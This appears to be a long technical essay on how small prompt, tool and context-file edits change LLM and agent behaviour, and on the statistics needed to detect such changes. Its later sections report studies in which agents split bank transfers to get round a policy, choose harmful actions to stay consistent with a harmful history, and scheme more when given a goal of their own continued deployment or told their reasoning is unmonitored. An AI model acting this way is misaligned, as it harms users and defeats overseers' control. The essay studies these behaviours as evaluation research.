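If 10% of tasks have different outcomes before and after a change, with 6.5% going from success to failure and 3.5% from failure to success, the success rate falls by three points. Detecting that fall takes about 870 tasks.

The 10% is an assumption, and the required number of tasks is proportional to it, so if 20% of outcomes differ, the requirement doubles to about 1,740. A tester can estimate d with a small pilot before running the full test. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factor of 4.3 in this example is plausible for two versions that share a model but would be optimistic for two different models.

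The first mini-SWE-agent edit shows why pairing matters. If the two versions' results are treated as separate samples of 500, the fall from 56.4% to 50.6% has a 95% interval from −12.0 to +0.4 percentage points, which includes zero. But both versions attempted the same 500 issues. The paired interval excludes zero unless the versions had different outcomes on more than 44% of the issues, so the fall is very probably real.

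Researchers have known for some time that language-model tests are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned that a small test set can reliably reveal only large improvements, and the same holds for losses. Under the assumptions above, 200 paired tasks would detect a three-point fall only about 27% of the time, and 500 tasks would do so about 57% of the time. A team could test an edit on such a set for weeks, find no regression and still have missed one, because longer testing helps only if it adds tasks or runs.

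### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

An engineer might run the same 200 tasks before and after an edit and find that 13 tasks that used to succeed now fail, while 7 that used to fail now succeed. The success rate has fallen by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to +1.4. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. A hurried engineer may therefore report that the edit caused no regression, even though the data are also compatible with a fall of 7 points.

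The ordinary test assumes that the edit makes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it, which rarely happens when the test is small. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the edit does unacceptable harm and requires the data to rule this out. The tester first declares a margin m, the largest tolerable fall. The edit passes only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for its effect is above −m.

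In the example that limit is −6.7 points, so with a margin of 2 points the edit fails the test, even though nobody has shown that it did harm. The person who wants to release the edit now has to show that any loss is within the margin, and a small sample makes the edit more likely to fail.

A strict margin requires many tasks. If 10% of outcomes differ and the edit truly makes no difference on average, a test with 80% power needs about 690 tasks for a margin of 3 points, 1,550 for 2 points and 6,200 for 1 point. The tester has to decide how much loss the edit's benefits are worth and set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a margin that the edit passes.

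An equivalence test applies the same reasoning in both directions, so it also checks that any increase isn't too large. A developer might worry about both directions for a refusal rate, but one is enough for coding success because nobody minds an improvement. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used an equivalence test to check whether cheaper systems matched stronger models on 635 paired items, with a margin of 5 points. One system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best GPT-4.1 system would have needed a margin of 12 points. Each system ran only once per item, so the result doesn't account for variation between runs.

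*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support and lets readers judge whether it is tight enough. Reporting the margin also addresses the opposite problem in very large tests, where a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

People who claim that a change is harmless rarely state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources on compressed models, which take less memory and are supposed to perform as well as the originals. None of the claims of equivalence could be checked against a standard that the source itself had set. In one example, certifying a margin of 2 points would have required 2,730 items, nearly three times the number used. The audit also compared models item by item in 1,707 public pairs of results. The typical share of items whose outcome changed was about five times the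 typical change in the average, so a stable average can hide changes on individual items. Compression alters the model itself, so the ratio may differ for prompt edits.

### Releasing gradually, watching and rolling back

Even a good test set differs from what users do, so a careful developer first gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them over the same days with everyone else, who keeps the old one. If the group with the old version is very large, almost all the noise comes from the small group, and about 1,900 independent sessions with the new version are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 67%. In practice the developer needs more, because sessions by the same user tend to resemble each other.

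Random assignment would also have helped Anthropic separate the effects of its March and April changes. If it had applied the lower effort setting, the cleared reasoning and the word limits to separately chosen random groups of users, it could have compared each group with the remaining users on any given day, whatever else had changed. Its postmortem does not describe such a comparison.

Real sessions are harder to evaluate than test cases because they have no answer key. The developer has to rely on signs such as complaints, ratings, or how often people undo the agent's edits, and a wrong answer that sounds clever may do well on some of these. A trial also has to run long enough, since one that ended after half an hour could not have exposed a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity. Developers use the term "soak period" for the time a change spends in limited release before it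 goes further. A small trial will still miss failures too rare for a test suite to catch, which matter more for safety than for coding quality.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback and keep the previous version ready. Anthropic removed the word limits after four days but restored the old effort setting only after 34. Removing one instruction may also leave others that have a similar effect. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. The phrases the user quoted, including "short and concise", are not from the line Anthropic removed, so they may be separate instructions that Anthropic never promised to remove. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better work. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it gives no measurements, and the script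 also targeted several other habits.

### What became of Anthropic's promised controls

Anthropic promised a set of controls in April, but it had made a similar promise before. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one commenter asked why the additional quality evaluations that Anthropic had promised after a September 2025 postmortem had caught neither the prompt change nor the reasoning bug. Anthropic's April account partly explains this. It evaluated the prompt change too narrowly, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the state that the bug depended on.

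The best later evidence comes from Willison's July 2026 interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

| Anthropic's promise in April | What the team described in July |
|---|---|
| More staff will use the exact public version | Staff get features before the public; no figure for use of the public version |
| Better automated code review | Code that caused an incident goes into a test set for the review tool |
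| Broad evaluations for each model at every change to the system prompt | External and internal suites, and new tests based on user complaints |
| Continued removal tests on individual lines, and tools for auditing prompt changes | A designated owner must approve every change to the prompt |
| Instructions for one model will apply only to that model | Different models have different system prompts |
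| Soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence | Release to staff and some early customers first; no details of later stages |

The separate prompts per model directly fix one part of the April failure. The tests built from complaints are also a new kind, covering habits that annoy people without making the code wrong, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" and that the team's behavioral tests did not cover everything.

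Neither Wu nor Shihipar said how many edits Anthropic's tests had stopped, how many the company had rolled back after release, or how often users found a problem first. Without those figures, readers can't tell how well the controls work.

Three days after the interview appeared, Anthropic announced a much larger edit in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Shihipar. The team reported removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Some of the old prompt's rules, such as a default of writing no comments in code, were wrong for some requests and sometimes conflicted with what users asked for. Removing them may well have helped. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a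 sample of its own coding tests.

But before April 16, Anthropic had concluded something close to "no measurable loss" about the word limits. Its announcement doesn't give a margin, the number of tasks or a confidence interval. If the evaluations compared results with and without the limits on 500 tasks, and outcomes differed on 10% of them, they would miss a drop of three percentage points more than 40% of the time.

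## Experiments on prompt wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that edits as small as removing a colon, which don't change a prompt's instructions, could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Later work suggests that part of such effects comes from how answers are scored, and current models seem steadier on average. But average steadiness is weak evidence about how a model will respond to the particular edit a developer plans to make.

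### The FormatSpread experiments

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating prompt formats. A prompt such as "Passage: … Answer: …" consists of fields, each with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for text. The rules can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of lists, so option (A) can become option [A] or option (I). The words stay the same, so all formats generated from one original should mean the same thing.

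The researchers used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from a public collection. Each prompt contained the task's instruction, one or five solved examples and a new case to solve. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each task, they wanted to find the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

Running hundreds of formats on every test case takes a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose which formats to run. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. In each round, it draws one value at random from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on another batch of cases, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that look poor soon stop getting runs. After half the allotted runs, it picks the lowest draw instead,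 to find the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, this method estimated the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats to within 1 percentage point. Dividing the same number of runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The most extreme example of a small edit was removing the colons after "passage" and "answer", which raised accuracy on one task from 4.3% to 82.6%.

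Testing a few similar formats may not show a forecaster which further changes would improve accuracy. Sclar and colleagues made chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about 33% of the chains, which is what a random order would give. The share should be higher if accuracy varied smoothly between similar formats. Noise probably explains part of this result, because with 250 test cases per format, a measured accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. Formats of nearly equal quality would therefore come out in random order anyway.

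Results from one model also did not predict another's well. When the scores of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points with one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

### One prompt is one draw

Suppose a developer measures accuracy with a single prompt template, a fixed text with a slot for each question. The developer could have written many other templates that ask for the same thing, each with its own accuracy. The measured accuracy is one draw from the distribution of these accuracies. The error bars described earlier account for the choice of questions but not the wording, and adding more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from wording.

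If accuracy across equivalent wordings has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two randomly chosen wordings has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). So when a developer compares a prompt with a length limit to one without, a 4-point gap could come from the phrasing alone.

Sensitivity to exact wording matters less when deciding whether to release a particular text, because the developer can test exactly what users will get, but it matters a lot when drawing general lessons from the test. The claim that length limits harm coding covers many possible instructions, and Anthropic's experience with one of them supports it only weakly. Testing several wordings of the same instruction would show whether the effect comes from the instruction's meaning.

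Testing 100 templates on a whole benchmark costs 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval. It runs each template on a small share of the questions and predicts the remaining results. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question j correctly with template i, and 0 otherwise. PromptEval assumes that

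P(Y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j)),

where θ_i is the quality of the template and β_j the difficulty of the question. The formula comes from educational testing, where θ_i would be a pupil's ability. With θ = 1 and β = 0 the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and for a harder question with β = 2 the chance falls to 27%.

In its simplest form, PromptEval estimates a separate θ for each template. In other versions it computes θ_i as a weighted sum of the template's features, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning). What PromptEval learns about one template then also informs its estimates for similar ones. Fitting the weights takes a few seconds on a laptop. The estimated accuracy of template i on all J questions is

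Ŝ_i = (1/J) × [correct answers on the questions run + sum of predicted probabilities on the rest].

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks. One was MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which they ran 15 open models with 100 prompt templates each. PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracy across templates with as many model runs as two to four ordinary single-template evaluations. Estimating the extremes took more runs than estimating the median, which is a drawback for anyone worried about the worst prompts.

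PromptEval is an early learned predictor of prompt effects, because it fits a model to measured results and forecasts unmeasured ones. However, in most of the experiments every template received at least one run, so they mainly show that PromptEval can fill gaps in a table of results, which is easier than forecasting the effect of a new edit. Because the formula subtracts difficulty from template quality, it also assumes that a template that is better than another on one question is better on every question. This strong assumption may be good enough for estimating an average, but it means the formula cannot represent an edit that helps with some inputs and harms others.

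The worst wording is also hard to identify without running it. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a set of realistic requests. A grader compared each answer with one from a GPT-4 model. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate was 54.9% with the best wording of every query and 9.4% with the worst. Picking the extremes of eleven noisy scores (the original query and its ten paraphrases) exaggerates this gap. The researchers also looked for signs that a wording would do badly and found no reliable ones. Three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of queries. Neither a model's activations nor the probability it assigned to the wording predicted performance adequately. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) has since made such prediction a formal task with a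 public dataset.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. If a new prompt makes this more common, measured accuracy falls even if the model answers correctly just as often. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way.

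One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted options, without generating an answer. This can be misleading if the model was about to begin with something else. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

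FormatSpread's results are open to this objection. Changing one element of a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the scorer required an exact match at the start of the output, but in only 11% when it compared option probabilities. Hua and colleagues criticize the second scorer too, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports them. Scoring several paraphrases of each answer option along with the original reduced the accuracy gaps it examined by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

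The human checks in *Flaw or Artifact?* still show plenty of sensitivity to prompt wording. Annotators read answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict on correctness under every template for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, at least one rewording changed the verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verdict changed for 48%. Annotator mistakes may account for some of these changes, and the rest can largely cancel out in the average accuracy.

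Models used as judges are also sensitive to prompt wording. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions, and the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether visible features of a judge's prompt, such as its length, choice of verb or layout of criteria, explained how well judging models agreed with each other, and none did better than chance.

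A formatting failure can also be a real fault. The fine-tuned model described earlier gave answers outside its five permitted options, so it would have failed in any program that expected one of them.

### What newer models have changed

The models in FormatSpread are long obsolete. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (April 2026), Ku tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One condition had no system prompt, another assigned an expert persona and a method for eliminating options, and the third required a single-letter answer. These edits are bigger than a missing colon, but accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8% for GPT-5 and between 97.8% and 98.0% for Claude Opus 4. Equivalence tests with a margin of 2 points confirmed that the differences were negligible for both models.

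These questions are easy for such models, which limits what we can conclude from the result. A change in wording is unlikely to alter an answer that a model gives with near certainty. Two small models that scored between 57% and 63% also showed no significant differences, but the data could not establish equivalence for them.

Small models can still be very sensitive to the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a task of labeling film reviews as positive or negative, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across prompts ranged from 2.8 to 91.6 points, and model size did not predict it. The largest gap looks like a scoring or formatting failure, because the model must have scored below 9% with its worst prompt, when guessing would score about 50%.

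Typing errors still impair frontier models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's scores on four benchmarks by an average of 14.7 points with thinking mode on and about 9 points in standard mode. It concludes that reasoning makes the model more fragile, though 100 questions per benchmark is weak evidence for that comparison. Unlike careful rewording, typing errors can also remove information from the prompt.

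Less evidence is available on behaviors other than accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives models situations where they must choose whether to deal first with a living being or an object. It found no statistically reliable change in four models' choices when another model rephrased 262 of the prompts. Two judging models had first removed any rewrite that seemed to alter the meaning. Developers don't usually check their edits that strictly, and most edits are meant to change the meaning somewhat.

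Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied edits of that kind on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote eight types of safety instruction at three levels of clarity, with three wordings of each combination. A change in refusals can mean that the model has got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only that it refuses more readily. To separate these, they calculated

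d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means readier refusal.

The instructions mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 with instructions to answer directly and 0.302 with instructions to refuse harmful requests, and it fell in all 13 models. If d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, is 2.35, close to the reported averages, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A reviewer could therefore predict the direction of such an edit's effect, and should expect it to block some legitimate requests too. The evidence for individual frontier models is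 limited because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

### Forecasting prompts and test-like wording

Two experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting results on how much short additions to a prompt matter. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models for probabilities on 100 forecasting questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared a plain prompt with 37 modified ones, including some with advice to reason step by step or to start from the historical frequency of similar events.

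The study measured accuracy with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and the models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. In the main analysis, 35 of the 37 prompt modifications had no significant effect, and the other two made the forecasts worse, by 0.030 and 0.033. One of those two was an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. A simpler secondary analysis also found small improvements from three prompts.

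A second experiment added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts. Only one prompt, a procedure written by expert human forecasters, had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the models' forecasts worse by 0.023.

The standard error of each estimate in the first experiment was about 0.0055, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of 0.01, about 5% of the average score. The prompts also changed how far forecasts were from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points with the plain prompt, 17.2 with step-by-step reasoning and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change accuracy. The Brier score penalizes wrong forecasts more the further they are from 50%.

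Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found much larger shifts in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it the same tasks worded either like an exam or like a casual request. In 50 runs per condition on arithmetic problems, exam-like wording reduced the share of responses that contained only the answer by 40 to 42 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium reasoning effort and 12 at high effort.

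Ahmed and colleagues interpret such shifts as evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes a test and changes its behavior. Their design can't establish this because the exam-like prompts asked the model to show its working, while the casual ones asked only for an answer. A model that was just following instructions would produce the same pattern.

Another of their comparisons kept the arithmetic the same and changed what the prompt praised. The model gave 8 wrong, unhedged answers when the prompt praised confident, concise answers, and 4 when it praised caution. At high reasoning effort, it solved 16 of 24 problems with the first wording and 19 with the second. At medium effort, it solved 15 with both. Differences this small could be due to chance. If the difference in confident errors is real, it would matter to a medical or legal product even if accuracy barely changed.

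The two sets of results are compatible because most of the forecasting prompts had little effect on accuracy, while the clearest effects on GPT-OSS-20B were on the form of its answers. Whether an edit is harmful can depend on what is measured, so the claim that small edits do little is incomplete unless it specifies which behavior it covers.

### From most edits to this one

Of the 55 modified prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested, 52 had no significant effect on accuracy in the main analyses. It is therefore reasonable to bet that the next small edit will probably do little, but that is a poor reason to skip testing it. The other three prompts reduced accuracy, and a reviewer would have had trouble picking them out because they sounded like good advice. A low risk per edit also accumulates over many edits. If a product's edits did harm at the same rate, independently of each other,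 20 edits would include at least one harmful one about two times in three, though the rate for system prompts may be quite different.

Researchers often summarize a model's sensitivity in one number, such as the average change in a behavior across many rewordings. If 98 of 100 edits change a behavior rate by 0.1 percentage points and the other two change it by 30, the average change is about 0.7 points. The average would be the same if every edit changed the rate by about 0.7 points, though none would then have a large effect. A single score for the whole set can't rank the edits within it, and neither can a forecast of no change for every edit. The score may still help a developer decide how much testing to plan when switching to a new model.

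Averaging over inputs also hides cases where a change in wording makes performance worse. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 100 times each, with the opening "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They found no significant difference between the two over the whole set. But the success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another.

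With 198 questions and 100 runs per wording, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of about 20 points, so some of the smaller differences listed, at 22 or 23 points, are doubtful. The two largest are far above 20 points. PromptEval's formula couldn't represent this pattern, because it would make one of the two openings better on every question.

The results also depended on what counted as success. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in most runs hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at majority answers would have missed the loss of reliability.

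*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) instead records the largest drop in a reasoning model's accuracy, not the average. It takes problems that the model always solves in their original form and rewrites them in seven ways, including new names, distracting details and typing errors. It calls the model's success robust if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points under the worst type of rewrite, and spurious if it falls by 25 or more. The largest drop is a better warning than the average, but it covers only the types of rewrite tested.

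The effect of a small prompt edit can depend heavily on the input. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which they chose the next action after reading a record of earlier ones. He then added a sentence to the system prompt requiring behavior consistent with that record. The sentence seems harmless, and a developer who wants a predictable agent might add it. When the earlier actions were all safe, no model given the sentence chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. When the earlier actions were harmful, the sentence raised the rate of harmful choices from 0% to between 91% and 98% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

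Rodríguez Salgado turned reasoning off wherever he could, so the same models might do better in normal use. But a test on ordinary records would have found no problem with the sentence, however many scenarios the test included. Testing on a cheaper model would not have revealed the problem either. With harmful records, the sentence raised GPT-5.4's rate by 93 points but raised the rate of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, by only 3.

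## Changes to tools and to the material in context

Rodríguez Salgado gave his models a finished record of earlier actions. A working agent builds that record itself, so an edit that changes one choice can also change the tool results that every later choice depends on. This can make the edit's effect on the finished task hard to predict, even when the first step is obvious.

### How one choice spreads through a run

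Runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently even when nobody has edited anything. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software issues, combining three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on every issue, for a total of 60,000 runs.

One issue concerned the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, later put its new code in the wrong place, and failed. The second searched the whole directory, explored the code more widely, and solved the issue.

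Runs usually diverged early. With the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. A prompt edit will probably make a run diverge just as early. Forecasters can't expect to predict the path of an individual run, so they have to forecast rates.

An edit also has more chances to change an agent's behavior in a long run. If it has a 1% chance of changing the agent's choice at each step, independently of the other steps, it would alter about 39% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Many of those runs would still succeed, because an agent can often find the right file another way.

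But agents don't reliably recover from errors partway through a task. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false but plausible results from a web search, a code executor or a second language model. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68% of the time with web search. The false results often replaced correct answers that the models gave without tools.

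For these reasons, testing an edit to an agent takes many tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the success rate over 500 issues typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between repeated runs. If the issues are independent, rerunning an unchanged agent must change the outcome on about 22.5% of them (2 × 500 × 0.015²). The earlier calculation for a three-point fall assumed that 10% of outcomes differ and gave 870 paired tasks. If 22.5% differ, the same test needs about 1,960.

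Changing a single setting can also affect one model much more than another. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its usual temperature and 63.8% at zero. Scores varied between runs about as much at zero as at the usual temperatures.

### Tool descriptions and tool order

A model chooses among tools by their names, descriptions and arguments, because it has no access to the code behind them. A developer can therefore change which tool an agent uses without changing what any tool does.

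Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten sets of five interchangeable services, such as five that forecast the weather, and wrote 100 requests per set that any of the five could handle. They rotated the list so that each service came first once for every request. A model with no preferences would choose each service, and each position in the list, 20% of the time. They measured departures from this with

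δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|,

where P_i is the share of calls that go to service i, or to position i. All seven models showed clear preferences. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a δ of 0.504 for position, which is what would result if one position received about 70% of the calls. For such a model, reordering the tool list is an edit with a large effect.

Most of the seven models favored the same services, so a test on one gives some guidance about another. The best predictor of a choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning, and small changes to a description could shift choices significantly. But none of the factors the researchers examined fully explained the preferences. All of the models are also now old.

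In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured how better descriptions affect which server a model chooses. They took ten groups of five real servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The servers in each group had equivalent functions. In each group they rewrote one server's descriptions to be accurate, complete and clear about the tool's purpose, and left the other four alone. Over 1,000 requests, the model chose the server with the rewritten descriptions 72% of the time.

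Wang and colleagues compare this share with the 20% expected from random choice. The same server's share before the rewrite would be a better baseline, and it may have been far from 20%, given the preferences found in *BiasBusters*. The four competing servers' descriptions also had not been improved, and the rewritten server's advantage would presumably shrink if they were.

Another experiment varied one quality of the tool description at a time and kept the code fixed. Stating clearly what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect. The model chose the tool 17.8% of the time when the description did this well and 6.2% when it did it badly. Conciseness made a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The benefit of stating the purpose clearly was 14.2 points for the briefest requests and 9.5 for the most detailed, so improving this part of a description should matter more in a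 product whose users write short requests.

A model that chooses a tool more often may still fail to finish the task. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools and found that 56% of the descriptions did not clearly state the tool's purpose. When they added all the missing information to the descriptions, the median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67% and performance got worse in about one case in six.

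An agent may also ignore a new tool. *CodeCompass* (2026) describes a coding agent whose system prompt told it to call a tool for looking up a program's structure before editing any file. The agent never called the tool in 51 of 88 runs, including all 30 on tasks with structural dependencies, which the tool was meant for. A forecast that assumed the agent would follow the instruction would have been wrong for most runs. Runs that used the tool had nearly perfect scores, but the agent chose when to use it, so the scores may partly reflect which tasks it used the tool on.

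### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers often keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in their repository. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. The companies that make coding agents recommend these files, and several of their products include a command that writes one. A typical file contains an overview of the code and instructions for running tests, using tools and following local conventions.

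In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used 300 issues from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. Four agents attempted each task once with no file, once with a file generated by the agent's recommended command and, where one existed, once with the developers' file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model.

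| Tasks | File | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular projects | Generated | −0.5% | +2.45 | +20% |
| 138 from less-known projects | Generated | −2% | +3.92 | +23% |
| 138 from less-known projects | Developers' own | +2.4% | +3.34 | +19% |

The figures are average changes compared with having no file. None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the increase in cost with generated files clearly was. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

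Some of the behavior was easy to predict from the text of the files. If a file mentioned the Python package manager uv, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents also ran more tests and read more files. This extra work explains much of the cost, but it didn't help them solve more tasks.

Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with an overview as without one, even though helping agents find their way around is one of the main reasons to write an instruction file. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps with an overview, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its context.

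Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now and to write down only what an agent couldn't learn from the existing documentation. The finding on cost is well supported, but the finding on success is weaker because four agents on 138 tasks make only 552 paired attempts. If outcomes differ on about 20% of those pairs, as the noise in coding agents suggests, the test has 80% power only for effects of about 5 percentage points or more. The files written by developers could well have a real benefit of 2 points that the test didn't detect.

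The file may also have effects that this evaluation didn't measure. An agent succeeded if its code passed the tests, so following a project's conventions didn't count. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study of Codex agents that found gains in efficiency, but notes that that study didn't control for how the file reached the agent. A file the harness loads in full at the start may work differently from one the agent looks up when needed.

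### Tools, goals and rule-breaking

A model that describes a rule correctly in conversation may still break it when it has a tool. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank whose policy prohibited both transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. They gave two open models the same prompts and policy with and without a tool for making transfers. In one case, a model asked to send $2,000 refused when it had no tool but sent $1,000 twice when it had one.

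Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the policy when it could only write text. With the tool, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because a model without the tool can't make a transfer. Comparing prompts with the tool present is fairer. Among these, describing the request as an emergency raised Mistral 7B's violation rate from 0% to 18% but, surprisingly, lowered Llama's from 63% to 12%.

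Even a tool's name can change how often a model uses it. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to a tool, told them in the system prompt that it was unsafe to call, and explained the consequences of using it. Nearly all the models used the tool more when its name sounded harmless than when it sounded harmful, although they were warned in both cases.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied how prompt elements affect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with its assigned task. They wrote 400 scenarios with tools and files, and added or removed parts of the prompt. With none of the extra parts, five older models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Adding a long-term goal, such as ensuring the agent's own continued deployment, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures. Pressure alone, such as a threat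 to end the agent's contract if it found nothing serious, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

The goal changed the rate in the expected direction, but two other changes did not. Telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning raised the rate by about 5 points in each of the three closed models, o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any one of these increases could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three together. Claude's rate was 76% with the goal alone but 63% in the setup that also gave it a light hint about how to pursue the goal.

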